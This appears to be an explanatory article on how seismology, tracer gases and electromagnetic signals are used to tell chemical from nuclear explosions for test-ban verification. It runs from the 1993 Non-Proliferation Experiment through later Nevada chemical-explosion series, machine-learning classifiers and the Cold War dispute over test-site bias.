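Sandia National Laboratories had estimated the yields of American tests for over 30 years using five stations around the test site. It used the same stations for this explosion, which it compared with nine nuclear tests within 800 metres. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory seismic yield determination for the NPE*, by Rohrer, used curves fitted to nearby nuclear tests. *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network*, by Walter, Patton and Mayeda,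 used published magnitude-yield relations. A group from the University of Arizona set up ten stations in a line towards Utah.

| Team | Basis of the estimate | Nuclear-equivalent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Nine nearby nuclear tests | 1.6 kt |
| Rohrer | Curves fitted to nearby nuclear tests | 1.9 kt |
| Walter and colleagues | Published relations for two types of wave | 2.2 and 2.3 kt |
| Stump and colleagues | Small calibration shot and a model of nuclear sources | About 2 kt |
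| University of Arizona | Shear waves trapped in the crust | 1.5 kt |

Every estimate is above the actual energy of about 1 kiloton, so the chemical explosion produced a stronger signal than a nuclear one of equal energy would have. The teams disagreed about how much stronger. Rohrer and Walter's team both used the same four stations, so the difference between 1.9 and 2.3 kilotons comes from the analysis, not the instruments. Sandia's figure is an average of nine comparisons, which ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 kilotons depending on which nuclear test was the reference. The Arizona figure is the least reliable, because the waves it relies on are not well developed within 200 km of the source, where some of the stations stood.

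Walter and colleagues measured a magnitude of 4.16 from P-waves that had travelled along the top of the mantle and 4.59 from shear waves trapped in the crust. Both magnitudes correspond to nearly the same yield, so each type of wave needs its own constants for converting magnitude to yield.

Seismic arrays in Norway and Germany, more than 8,000 km away, also detected the explosion automatically, according to the *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1993) from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre. The estimated magnitude was 4.10, almost the same as the 4.14 for Hunters Trophy. The location estimate was much poorer. With usable detections from only two arrays, both in Europe, the system placed the explosion off the coast of California, with an error ellipse that extended more than 3,000 km from its centre along the longer axis.

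### Why a chemical explosion couples better

Kamm and Bos estimate that a nuclear device releases its energy in about a microsecond and a chemical charge in about a millisecond, and that the nuclear device's energy density is around a million times that of the chemical charge. The nuclear explosion vaporises and melts the rock around it, which uses energy that would otherwise drive the seismic wave. A chemical explosion is not intense enough to vaporise rock. The gas it leaves in the cavity may also push harder on the walls. Kamm and Bos estimate that gas from the blasting agent exerts about four times as much pressure as vaporised rock for the same energy per unit volume, though they warn that the late behaviour of such gases is poorly known.

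Computer models based on these processes give different estimates of the size of the effect. Lewis Glenn and Peter Goldstein of Livermore calculated that the long-period signal of the chemical explosion would be 1.9 times that of an equally energetic nuclear one, which agrees well with measurements. Kamm and Bos found only about 25 per cent more seismic moment, a standard measure of source strength at low frequencies. They also cite earlier calculations by other groups that gave factors of 1, 1.5 and 2 for various rocks and explosives.

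Neither of the two main simulations is fully reliable. Glenn and Goldstein's model put the corner frequency, above which a source's signal weakens rapidly, two to three times too high. They could correct the shape of the spectrum only by assuming unrealistically weak rock, which made the long-period signal about three times too strong. Kamm and Bos matched the nearby recordings reasonably well, but they too had to assume rock much weaker than tests suggested. They concluded that the conversion factor varies between one and two, depending on the rock, the explosive, the quantity compared and the method of analysis.

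A chemical surrogate for a 1-kiloton nuclear test would therefore need about 0.5 kilotons of explosive if the factor is 2, and 0.8 if it is 1.25. With the slope of 0.75 used above, choosing the wrong factor would put the magnitude off by about 0.15. That error is serious for estimating a test's yield, but it matters less for telling explosions from earthquakes, because analysts do that by comparing different parts of the same signal.

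### Telling the explosion from a nuclear test or an earthquake

A discriminant is a measured quantity that separates one kind of event from another. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides and so produces strong P-waves, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault and produces relatively more shear and surface waves. Several discriminants use this difference. Analysts can compare an event's body-wave magnitude, *m*b, with its surface-wave magnitude, *M*s. For the same *m*b, an explosion usually has a lower *M*s. With recordings made nearer the source, they can divide the strength of the P-waves by that of Lg, a train of shear waves trapped in the crust. This P/Lg ratio tends to be higher for explosions.

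In *The Non-Proliferation Experiment recorded at the Pinedale Seismic Research Facility*, Carr tested five discriminants on recordings from a station in Wyoming, about 840 km from the explosion. In three years the station had recorded 14 nuclear tests and four earthquakes from the area of the test site. Four of the discriminants, including *m*b–*M*s, separated the earthquakes from the nuclear tests, and all four grouped the chemical explosion with the nuclear tests. The chemical explosion's surface waves were too weak for the station to record clearly, so its *M*s is only an upper limit. The *m*b–*M*s result still holds, because weak surface waves indicate an explosion.

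Carr then added 29 events from elsewhere in the western United States, nearly all of them earthquakes, and most of the discriminants failed. Only *m*b–*M*s still separated explosions from earthquakes fairly well, though it placed two small Wyoming earthquakes on the explosion side. Carr attributes the failures to the rock along the seismic waves' path, which strongly affects the other measurements. A dividing line drawn with Nevada events may therefore be wrong for another region, so monitors would like surrogate explosions in places without a history of nuclear tests.

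The P/Lg ratio was the only discriminant that failed at the Wyoming station even for events from the test site, probably because of the station's local geology and the loss of high frequencies as the waves travelled. Walter and colleagues found that at the four Livermore stations, which were closer, the chemical explosion had almost the same P/Lg ratios as nuclear tests in N-Tunnel and elsewhere on the site.

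The most revealing result came from a discriminant that failed to separate some explosions from earthquakes. Kevin Mayeda of Livermore studied the coda, the last, scattered part of the Lg waves, and calculated the ratio of its strength at 1 to 2 Hz to its strength at 8 to 10 Hz. Nuclear tests at Yucca Flat, another part of the test site, generally had much higher ratios than those at Rainier Mesa. The chemical explosion and Hunters Trophy had the lowest ratios at the mesa, within the range for earthquakes.

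An analyst relying on this ratio would have missed a real nuclear test. The ratio misclassified the chemical explosion in the same way as the nuclear test nearby, which is what monitors need from a surrogate. Even without any nuclear tests at Rainier Mesa, a chemical explosion there would have shown that a rule based on Yucca Flat did not apply. Two events are a small sample, but a shared error is better evidence of similarity than a shared success, which might only mean that the discriminant was easy to satisfy.

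Researchers also looked for a difference in frequency content between chemical and nuclear explosions, but their findings conflict. Using gauges about 200 metres from the charge, Douglas Garbin of Sandia concluded that the chemical explosion was stronger at low frequencies and that nuclear tests contained more high-frequency energy. Walter's team, using stations hundreds of kilometres away and adjusting for magnitude, found that the chemical explosion had the least energy below 0.5 Hz and the most above 5 Hz. They cautioned that nuclear tests in N-Tunnel varied so much that this result might have nothing to do with the type of explosive. Because the direction of the difference changes with distance and method, it can't be used to establish whether an explosion was nuclear.

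### Other ways of telling them apart

Electromagnetic signals were more promising. Jerry Sweeney of Livermore measured low-frequency electric and magnetic fields about 500 metres from both Hunters Trophy and the chemical explosion. The nuclear test produced a short pulse with no measurable delay, to within 5 milliseconds, while the chemical explosion produced a broader pulse that began 10 to 15 milliseconds after detonation. Sweeney did not know what caused the first signal in either case, and he compared only one explosion of each kind.

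Hannon thought instruments this close to an explosion could serve as a confidence-building measure, although they cannot help find a secret test. If a state announced a large chemical explosion and allowed monitors near it, the timing of the pulse could help show that nobody had set off a nuclear device instead.

An attempt to detect the explosion by its effect on the upper atmosphere failed. Sound waves from an underground explosion can rise into the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer that reflects some radio signals, and disturb it enough to affect radio reception. The method works better by day, because the lower ionosphere loses much of its charge after sunset. Joseph Fitzgerald of Los Alamos used commercial medium-wave radio stations to look for a disturbance from the midnight explosion and found none. Calculations based on daytime measurements of Hunters Trophy suggested that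 he should have seen a signal. Fitzgerald thought the most likely reason was that the available stations were on the wrong frequencies and in the wrong places to probe the lower ionosphere. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether chemical and nuclear explosions differ in their effect on the ionosphere.

### The gas-tracer test

The day after the explosion, geologists found no visible trace of it on top of the mesa. *Bomb testers beware* (Skindrud, 1996) reports slight signs later, such as trees that lost their leaves unusually early. On-site inspectors might likewise see little after a well-contained nuclear test, and would depend heavily on detecting radioactive gases. Two of the most useful are xenon-133 and argon-37, which nature produces only in tiny amounts. They also decay quickly, with half-lives of about 5 and 35 days, so finding them would show that the explosion was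 recent.

A chemical explosion doesn't produce the radioactive gases that a nuclear test does. *Barometric Gas Transport Along Faults and Its Application to Nuclear Test-Ban Monitoring* (Carrigan, Heinle and colleagues, 1997) describes how the Livermore team instead put bottles of two harmless tracers in the chamber for the explosion to release. The tracers were sulfur hexafluoride, a heavy gas that spreads slowly through air, and helium-3, a rare, light form of helium that spreads about eight times as fast. Over the next 508 days the team collected about 200 gas samples from the mesa, mostly through steel tubes driven 1.5 to 5 metres into faults and fractures.

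Gas that simply diffused through 400 metres of rock would take far too long to arrive. The team expected changes in the weather to carry it instead, by a process called barometric pumping:

- When air pressure at the surface falls, gas underground is at higher pressure than the air above and flows up through fractures.
- On the way, some of it diffuses into pores in the fracture walls.
- When air pressure rises again, fresh air pushes the gas in the fracture back down, but gas in the pores stays where it is.
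- At the next fall in pressure, the stored gas returns to the fracture and continues upwards from its new, higher position.

Repeated cycles of atmospheric pressure move gas towards the surface, even if the pressure rises and falls by equal amounts. A single long, deep drop in pressure, such as a large storm brings, can carry a slowly diffusing gas much of the way.

Sulfur hexafluoride first appeared 50 days after the explosion, following several large storms, in a fault several hundred metres from the point above the charge. The team measured 280 to 600 parts per trillion, against a background of a few parts per trillion. Helium-3 took 375 days to appear. It arrived later even though it spreads faster, because it escapes more readily into the fracture walls, so each fall in pressure carries it a shorter distance. In computer models with much less porous rock, the two gases arrived at about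 the same time.

Carrigan's team then used the model to predict when gases from a 1-kiloton nuclear explosion in the same place and weather would have become detectable. Xenon-133 would have reached detectable levels after about 50 days and argon-37 after about 80. Radioactive decay would have left only about one part in 700 of the original xenon by day 50, and about a fifth of the argon by day 80. The xenon would still have been detectable because, under the team's assumptions, the explosion would have produced nearly 700 times as much radioactivity in xenon-133 as in argon-37.

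An inspection normally lasts 60 days. If inspectors began work two weeks after the explosion, they would finish on day 74, after the predicted arrival of xenon but before that of argon. Carrigan and colleagues suggested timing an inspection to coincide with approaching storms and sampling along faults, even at some distance from the suspected explosion, instead of as near to it as possible.

The predictions go well beyond the evidence. They rest on two tracers, one mountain and the weather of one period, and the model had to fit arrival dates that depended on when someone took a sample. Sulfur hexafluoride was also missing from some later samples, so a negative result would not have shown that no explosion had occurred. Sample size was another concern. The team had needed only 10 to 50 cubic centimetres of gas per sample, but measuring radioactive gases may take up to a cubic metre, and drawing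 that much from shallow soil could pull in air from above. In a separate experiment, the team found that such air made up less than 10 per cent of the gas at their shallowest sampling point.

Instead of setting off another huge chemical explosion, later researchers released gases into cavities left by old nuclear tests, an approach described in *Nuclear Explosion Test Bed for OSI/IMS Gas Release Scenarios* (2013). One team injected radioactive argon and xenon along with sulfur hexafluoride and detected all three in soil gas, according to *Noble Gas Migration Experiment to Support Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Verification* (2015). *UNESE Phase 2* (2023) reports that after a similar injection in 2018, none of the radioactive tracers turned up in a monitoring borehole drilled from the surface. Gas from a real test may therefore reach inspectors at one site and not at another.

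### What the organisers concluded

Hannon drew two main conclusions from the seismic data. The first was that a compact chemical charge, detonated all at once and well underground, produces regional signals similar to those of a nuclear explosion of the same yield and depth, but larger. Monitors could therefore use such charges as surrogates to calibrate discriminants in particular regions. Walter and colleagues suggested the same for places where nobody has tested a nuclear weapon. The evidence for using these surrogates is good at Rainier Mesa, where chemical and nuclear explosions shared the same rock and many of the same stations. It is weaker for other rocks, since the experiment consisted of a single large explosion in wet tuff.

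Hannon also concluded that analysts can screen out most mine blasts because they are shallow, spread out and ripple-fired, and that the type of explosive matters little. A single deep charge lacks these features, and Walter's team warned that seismic methods might be unable to show that such an explosion was not nuclear. Thirty years of further research have not solved the problem. Harry Miley, a physicist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says in Newswise's *Was that explosion chemical or nuclear* that chemical and nuclear explosions "look identical" to a seismologist.

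Chemical explosions are useful for calibration because seismologists cannot tell their signals from those of nuclear explosions, and calibration only requires showing where explosions fall in relation to local earthquakes. But the experiment took place in a single mesa, so it could not establish how well the resemblance holds in harder or drier rock, or for explosions much smaller than a kiloton. American researchers later began new series of chemical explosions to find out.

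## Later chemical experiments and the identification of small tests

The explosion under Rainier Mesa tested one size of charge in one kind of rock. A banned test could be any size and in any rock, from granite to loose gravel, so monitors need to know how the signals change with both. Small explosions are especially difficult to identify. Seismologists can often recognise an explosion by its shallow depth, or because the ground first moves outwards at every station. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such methods as useful above about magnitude 3.5, but the American goal of 1994 went down to 2.5. Comparing body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes is little help at that size, since even the kiloton shot produced surface waves too weak for the Wyoming station to record clearly.

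Since 2011, American laboratories have set off at least a dozen buried chemical explosions at the Nevada site to fill these gaps. Much of the research concerns the P/S ratio, a discriminant that compares the strength of an event's P-waves with that of its shear waves, or S-waves.

### How the P/S ratio works

The P/Lg ratio that researchers measured in 1993 is one version of the P/S ratio. This ratio tends to be higher for explosions, which push outwards and in theory produce no S-waves, than for earthquakes, in which rock slips sideways.

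Pyle and Walter (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Emplacement Conditions on Explosion P/S Ratios*, describe the calculation. They first filter each recording into narrow frequency bands. Within each band, they measure the P-waves during the interval when waves travelling at 5 to 6 km/s should arrive, and the S-waves during the interval for 3 to 3.6 km/s. They then correct both strengths for distance, for the rock along the path and for the size of the event, on the assumption that the source was an earthquake. If *P* and *S* are the corrected strengths, the result is

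*R* = log₁₀ *P* − log₁₀ *S*.

An earthquake should give an *R* near zero, because the correction already assumes an earthquake, while an explosion should give a positive *R*. If *R* is 0.3, for example, the P-waves are twice as strong relative to the S-waves as they would be in an earthquake.

Real explosions do produce S-waves, and seismologists do not agree on why. P-waves and surface waves may scatter off irregularities in the rock and turn into S-waves. The explosion may also throw up the layers of rock above it, which then slap back down (called spall) and generate surface waves that convert in the same way. Some S-waves may come directly from the region around the charge. Each mechanism could depend differently on depth and rock, so until seismologists know which one dominates, they cannot confidently calculate *R* for untested conditions and have to measure it.

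### Why nearby stations are less reliable

The P/S ratio has worked well at many sites worldwide, but mostly with stations 200 to 1,500 km from the event and at frequencies above about 2 to 4 Hz. For a small explosion, analysts may have usable signals only from stations within 200 km.

Over a short path, a single fault or basin can change the P/S amplitude ratio considerably, whereas many small irregularities in the rock average out over a long one. The interval for measuring P-waves also shrinks from about 7 seconds at 200 km to two-thirds of a second at 20 km, so a small error in the assumed wave speed can make analysts measure the wrong part of the signal. Pyle and Walter (2019), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of P/S Amplitude Ratios for Local Distance Event Discrimination*, found that results from single stations within 200 km varied greatly at every frequency, but that averaging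 over the network improved the separation between event types above 6 Hz. In computer simulations, Pitarka and Walter likewise found that the shallow crust distorts the ratio at short range and that averaging helps.

An invented example shows how averaging can help. Suppose that *R* averages 0 for earthquakes and 0.3 for explosions, that single readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 around these averages, and that analysts call anything above 0.15 an explosion. With one station, they would miss about 35 per cent of explosions. With 16 stations whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.1 and they would miss about 7 per cent. But neighbouring stations often share an error, as they do when analysts locate an event, and averaging does not remove it. A small explosion may also be too weak for 16 stations to detect.

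### Ten explosions in granite and gravel

The Source Physics Experiment was set up to find out how explosions generate seismic waves, especially S-waves. The first phase was in granite and the second in dry alluvium, the loose sand and gravel that water washes down from mountains. *Acoustic Research under the Source Physics Experiment* (Wilson, Dannemann Dugick and colleagues, 2023) lists the ten shots.

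| Shot | Date | Rock | Yield (tons of TNT) | Depth (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPE-1 | 3 May 2011 | Granite | 0.09 | 55 |
| SPE-2 | 25 October 2011 | Granite | 1.0 | 46 |
| SPE-3 | 24 July 2012 | Granite | 0.9 | 47 |
| SPE-4 Prime | 21 May 2015 | Granite | 0.09 | 87 |
| SPE-5 | 26 April 2016 | Granite | 5.0 | 77 |
| SPE-6 | 12 October 2016 | Granite | 2.2 | 31 |
| DAG-1 | 20 July 2018 | Alluvium | 0.9 | 385 |
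| DAG-2 | 19 December 2018 | Alluvium | 51 | 300 |
| DAG-3 | 27 April 2019 | Alluvium | 0.9 | 150 |
| DAG-4 | 22 June 2019 | Alluvium | 10.4 | 52 |

All the shots in each phase used the same hole, so the waves from different shots took nearly the same path to any given station. As in 1993, researchers could divide one recording by another to cancel most of the path's effect. They also varied depth and charge size separately. DAG-1 and DAG-3, for example, used equal charges at very different depths. Past nuclear tests are less useful for separating the two effects, because testers usually buried larger devices deeper, roughly in proportion to the cube root of the yield.

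The rock strongly affected the strength of the signal. The 5-ton SPE-5, in granite, and the 51-ton DAG-2, in alluvium, produced seismic waves of about the same strength between 1 and 5 Hz, as Walter, Ford and Pitarka (2020) report in *Insights from the Source Physics Experiments on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions*. At higher frequencies, DAG-2's waves were weaker. An analyst who applied the granite results to DAG-2 would therefore have underestimated its yield by a factor of about ten.

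The shots also narrowed down the origin of the S-waves. Within a few kilometres of the explosions, the ground was already shaking about as strongly sideways as along the direction of travel, which means that much of the P-wave energy must scatter and convert to S-waves almost immediately. Several related series used charges at or just above the surface, and their P/S ratios were much like those of the buried shots. Pyle and Walter infer from this that damage to the surrounding rock is not a major source of S-waves, since a surface explosion should damage the rock very differently.

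Existing explosion models did not correctly predict how the mix of frequencies changes between small and large shots. Walter's team was using the data to develop a new model in 2020 and was still doing so five years later, according to *The Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions* (Walter, 2025).

Infrasound gave some information about depth. Wilson and colleagues report that explosions shallow enough to cause spall produced noticeable infrasound, while deeper ones did not. The ground array detected no infrasound from DAG-3, which was 150 metres deep, although a sensor hanging from a nearby crane did. If analysts have other evidence of an explosion, the absence of infrasound at ground stations can therefore help them put limits on its depth and yield.

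### How closely the ratios match those of nuclear tests

To check whether the chemical shots are good surrogates for nuclear tests, Pyle and Walter compared the shots' P/S ratios with those of past nuclear tests within 6 km and no more than 450 metres deep. Seven tests met these conditions for the granite site and 54 for the alluvium site. Only four stations, 170 to 410 km away, had usable recordings of both kinds of explosion. The granite shots' ratios matched the nuclear ones closely at every frequency. The alluvium shots' ratios fell within the nuclear range, but this was easier to achieve because the nuclear ratios there were so scattered.

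Closer stations would have been more relevant to small explosions, but most nuclear tests had overloaded the instruments there and cut off the peaks of the signal. Pyle and Walter found usable short-range recordings of only one nuclear test, Hazebrook, a set of three simultaneous explosions in February 1987. Their combined magnitude was 2.2, close to the size of SPE-5 and DAG-2. Hazebrook's ratios at stations 67 to 171 km away resembled those of the chemical shots. Although Hazebrook took place in alluvium, its ratios agreed better with those of the granite shots, which were 3 km closer to it than the alluvium shots were. At this range, the path the seismic waves travel seems to affect the ratios more than the rock around the charge does.

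A difference between the shots in the two rocks provides stronger evidence. At distances beyond about 150 km and frequencies above 8 Hz, SPE-5 consistently had a higher P/S ratio than DAG-2. Earlier work had found the same difference between nuclear tests in strong rock and those in weak, porous rock. The chemical shots therefore reproduced both the average of the nuclear data and its variation with rock type.

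The results were less encouraging at shorter range. The average ratio was positive very close to the explosions, fell to nearly zero at 25 to 30 km and recovered only at 80 to 100 km. At distances in between, a typical station would have recorded an explosion that looked like an earthquake. Ratios averaged over the whole network still separated the explosions well from earthquakes, and neither yield nor depth had a clear effect. Pyle and Walter conclude that analysts can identify small explosions if they have enough stations for a good average.

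They limit this conclusion to Nevada and the surrounding region, and to fairly small and shallow explosions. A much larger or deeper explosion might release stress already stored in the rock, as an earthquake does, and produce more S-waves. A surrogate can be trusted only within the range of rock, depth and size over which researchers have checked it. In the American experiments, that means up to 5 tons in granite, up to 51 tons in alluvium and about a kiloton in tuff. Applying the granite results to a suspected 500-ton test in another country would mean extrapolating to an explosion 100 times larger and to a new region.

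### An explosion in place of an earthquake

Explosions and earthquakes are difficult to compare because they usually happen at different depths. Most earthquakes are kilometres below the deepest nuclear test. Part of any difference in their P/S ratios may therefore come from depth and path, and a discriminant that relies on that difference may fail for an unusually shallow earthquake.

Rock Valley, in the south of the Nevada site, had such earthquakes in 1993. The largest had a magnitude of 3.7, and eleven more above magnitude 2 followed at depths of 1 to 3 km. Seismologists installed instruments early in the sequence, so they know the locations well. When they compared these earthquakes with nearby nuclear tests, they could not always tell the two apart.

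The third phase of the Source Physics Experiment is meant to set off chemical explosions where those earthquakes happened. *SPE Rock-valley-direct-comparison Chemical Explosions Near-field 3D Ground Motion Simulations and Predictions* describes two shots in dolomite, a hard rock similar to limestone. One would be equivalent to 1 ton of TNT at a depth of 1.8 km, and the other to 10 tons at 1.7 km. Seismic waves from the explosions and the earthquakes would then travel the same path to each station, so differences in the recordings would come only from the sources. According to *Rock Valley Direct Comparison instrumentation plan* (2023), nobody has made this comparison directly before.

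In April 2025, Walter still described the explosion as a future step, and the team was planning to drill into the fault for rock samples. The shots would also be several times deeper than any in the first two phases, so they would begin to test whether the earlier findings hold at greater depth.

### Physics Experiment 1

A nuclear test produces gases, sound and electromagnetic signals as well as seismic waves. A separate programme, Physics Experiment 1 (PE1), covers all four. It takes place in and around P Tunnel, under Aqueduct Mesa, where the rock resembles that around past nuclear tests. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes seven experiments: three chemical explosions, three releases of smoke or tracer gases into the air around the mesa, and one experiment with a large electromagnetic coil underground.

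The coil is used to calibrate electromagnetic measurements, much as a calibration shot is used for seismic ones. It emits a pulse of known strength and shape, so researchers can measure how the mesa weakens and distorts the pulse on its way to the surface. They can then correct the signals from the explosions for the same effect.

The three explosions use identical charges of 13.6 tonnes of high explosive, equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, but differ in how closely the charge contacts the rock. In a decoupled explosion, an air-filled chamber around the charge weakens the seismic signal. Using the same charge lets researchers attribute differences in the signals mainly to the surroundings.

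The first shot, on 18 October 2023, was fully coupled, with no air gap. Seismic stations recorded it at least 300 km away. The charge contained canisters of tracers, including radioactive xenon-127 and tritium, which sensors detected in the tunnel over the following hours and days. Detection was much easier than in the 1993 test, when tracer gas took 50 days to reach the top of the mesa. The team could also sample sealed boreholes in the surrounding rock, which showed in more detail how gas moves near the explosion. Foxe and Morris, in *Series of Chemical Explosive Experiments with Subsurface Noble Gas Transport*, add that the team later vented the tunnel gases outside to follow them through the air, and that it planned to drill back into the cavity.

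In PE1, researchers predict the signals from each shot, fire it, compare the recordings with the prediction and correct the model. Sean Ford of Lawrence Livermore published predictions of the ground motion in 2020, three years before the first shot. Predicting first matters because a modeller who already has the recordings can adjust a simulation until it fits, even if its physics is wrong. Stephen Myers, also of Livermore, says in the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024) that comparison with such experiments is the only way to be confident in the simulations.

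A simple model treats the hot, electrically charged gas from an explosion as a bubble that expands and pushes aside the Earth's magnetic field. *Signatures of underground chemical explosions* (Junor, 2025) reports evidence of such gas in the recordings from the first shot, but the direction of the earliest electromagnetic signal did not match the model's prediction. Sweeney had recorded early signals of unknown origin from both explosions he studied in the 1990s, so the cause of such early signals is still unknown. *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025) reports that the first shot also led researchers to revise their ideas about how electromagnetic waves and carbon monoxide travel through the rock.

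Later shots can then test a corrected model. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that runs the American nuclear weapons programme, set off another chemical explosion with radioactive tracers in P Tunnel. The agency described the explosion's main purpose as improving the detection of decoupled explosions (NNSA, 2026). The announcement does not name the shot, but the description fits the decoupled explosion that Myers and colleagues had scheduled for 2026. The third explosion, which will be partly decoupled, is due in 2027.

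The announcement also describes decoupling as the method China used in its alleged test of June 2020. China called that accusation "entirely unfounded", as Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment*. The new data could help outsiders judge whether a signal like the one at Makanchi can support such a claim, but the project team releases the data from each experiment only after two years. On that schedule, the first shot's data were due for release in October 2025, and those from the 2026 explosion will be due in autumn 2028.

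### Classifiers trained on chemical explosions

Seismologists can also use machine learning to identify small explosions. They train a neural network on recordings they have labelled as earthquakes or explosions, without specifying which differences to look for. These networks perform very well on recordings from the places covered by their training data, but worse on recordings from elsewhere.

Kong and colleagues trained a neural network on 90 chemical explosions and several hundred earthquakes from four places in the western United States, including the granite site in Nevada. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen explosion recording as more explosion-like than a randomly chosen earthquake recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. When they divided the recordings at random into training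 and test sets, the network scored 0.99, while the P/S ratio alone scored 0.872. The network therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly, compared with about 13 in 100 for the ratio.

They then trained the network on three regions and tested it on the fourth. Its performance fell markedly, while the P/S ratio's fell only slightly. A network that combined the raw recordings with the ratio did best in new regions, though it also lost accuracy. A random split is a weak test because it can put recordings of the same explosion in both the training and test sets, and the network can learn incidental features of a region. Kong and colleagues warn that such a network may even rely on where or when events happen.

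Labels can also be wrong. One of the four datasets came from a survey in which researchers set off 41 charges around California's Salton Sea. The US Geological Survey's earthquake list for the area included six of these charges. The researchers could correct the error because they knew when and where each charge had gone off, which they would not have known for a secret explosion.

Later attempts to make classifiers transfer better have had mixed results. Kong, Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination*, built a physical relationship into the training, but the new network did not consistently outperform one that learned from the data alone. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) describes a network that did very well on events in the Pacific Northwest. On outside data, it often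 mistook surface events such as landslides for explosions, and explosions recorded at close range for surface events. Adding thousands of outside recordings to the training data helped with the landslides, but the network still performed poorly on the nearby explosions. However, a network trained in France classified more than 95 per cent of British events correctly.

For a test ban, the most useful figure would be the share of nuclear tests that a classifier misses after training only on chemical explosions and earthquakes. There seems to be no published figure for this. Kong and colleagues cite a neural network from 1990 that correctly classified 97 per cent of Nevada nuclear tests and earthquakes, but it had learned from nuclear tests at the same site. The explosions in their own study were all chemical. The similarity that Pyle and Walter found gives some reason to expect a classifier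 based on P/S ratios to recognise a nuclear test. It gives less support to a network that works from the raw recordings, which may rely on features of chemical explosions that nobody has compared with nuclear ones. Researchers could measure the error rate on old recordings of nuclear tests, but Hazebrook is the only small test recorded at short range in the Nevada data that Pyle and Walter examined.

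## Past nuclear tests, joint experiments and staged exercises

The old Nevada recordings are part of a much larger archive. The CTBT ended an era of more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in his anniversary speech. Nobody could order a nuclear test to calibrate the network after 1996, and specialists did much of the calibration for locating events without one. The rest relied on real tests. Seismologists used them to learn how to recognise an underground nuclear explosion and estimate its size, and later needed recordings of them to show that chemical explosions are reasonable substitutes.

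### What the archive contains

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union about 700, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Most of the record of past tests therefore comes from these two countries. China has carried out 45 known tests. About a quarter of all tests took place in the atmosphere, where an explosion sends little of its energy into the ground. Nearly all the others were underground, and seismic stations recorded many of them from thousands of kilometres away.

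The superpowers collected these recordings mainly to follow each other's weapons programmes. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* describes a Soviet station at Borovoye in Kazakhstan, 10,000 km from Nevada, that began continuous monitoring of the American site in 1960 and added digital instruments in 1965. Western seismologists monitored Soviet tests in the same way. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed 96 explosions between 1965 and 1988 at Shagan River, part of the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk.

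Old recordings can also serve as templates for finding new events. An ordinary detector compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a long one, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It ignores the signal's shape. A correlation detector slides an old recording along the new data and calculates at each step how similar they are:

*c* = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / √(Σ *x*ᵢ² × Σ *y*ᵢ²).

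Here *x*ᵢ are the successive values of the template and *y*ᵢ those of the new data. A value of *c* near 1 means the two have the same shape, even if the new signal is much weaker. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that this method lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. The new event must be close to the old one, within several kilometres if the station is fairly near, because waves from elsewhere cross different rock and arrive with a different shape.

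Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Livermore wrote in a 2020 report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the IMS may be able to use templates from known test sites to detect underground explosions there down to a few tons of TNT or less. That is far below the 500 tonnes or so at which the network can identify a nuclear test. But the estimate is for detection, not identification, and it applies only to places that already have recorded events.

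### Why Soviet tests looked too large

The archive is uneven, and this caused a long dispute when the United States used its Nevada data to judge Soviet tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismic stations anywhere in the world could easily detect and identify an explosion of that size, so the dispute was about yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes it in detail.

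American analysts averaged the magnitudes from many stations and converted the average to a yield, using a relation fitted to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Elsewhere, the relation needs an extra term:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y* + *B*.

*B* is the test-site bias, which accounts for how well the deep rock under a site transmits P-waves. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of their energy, while the rock under eastern Kazakhstan absorbs less. The same yield therefore produces a lower magnitude in Nevada than at Semipalatinsk. If analysts leave out *B*, they overestimate the yield of tests at Semipalatinsk.

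American specialists had recognised the problem by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton test called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With the slope of 0.75 used earlier, an offset of only 0.43 magnitude units would produce that error.

In 1976 the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. The next year the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The panel accepted more false alarms so that it could be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. If the true bias was 0.4 and analysts corrected for only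 0.2, then with the same slope a legal test of 150 kilotons would on average look like one of about 280. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

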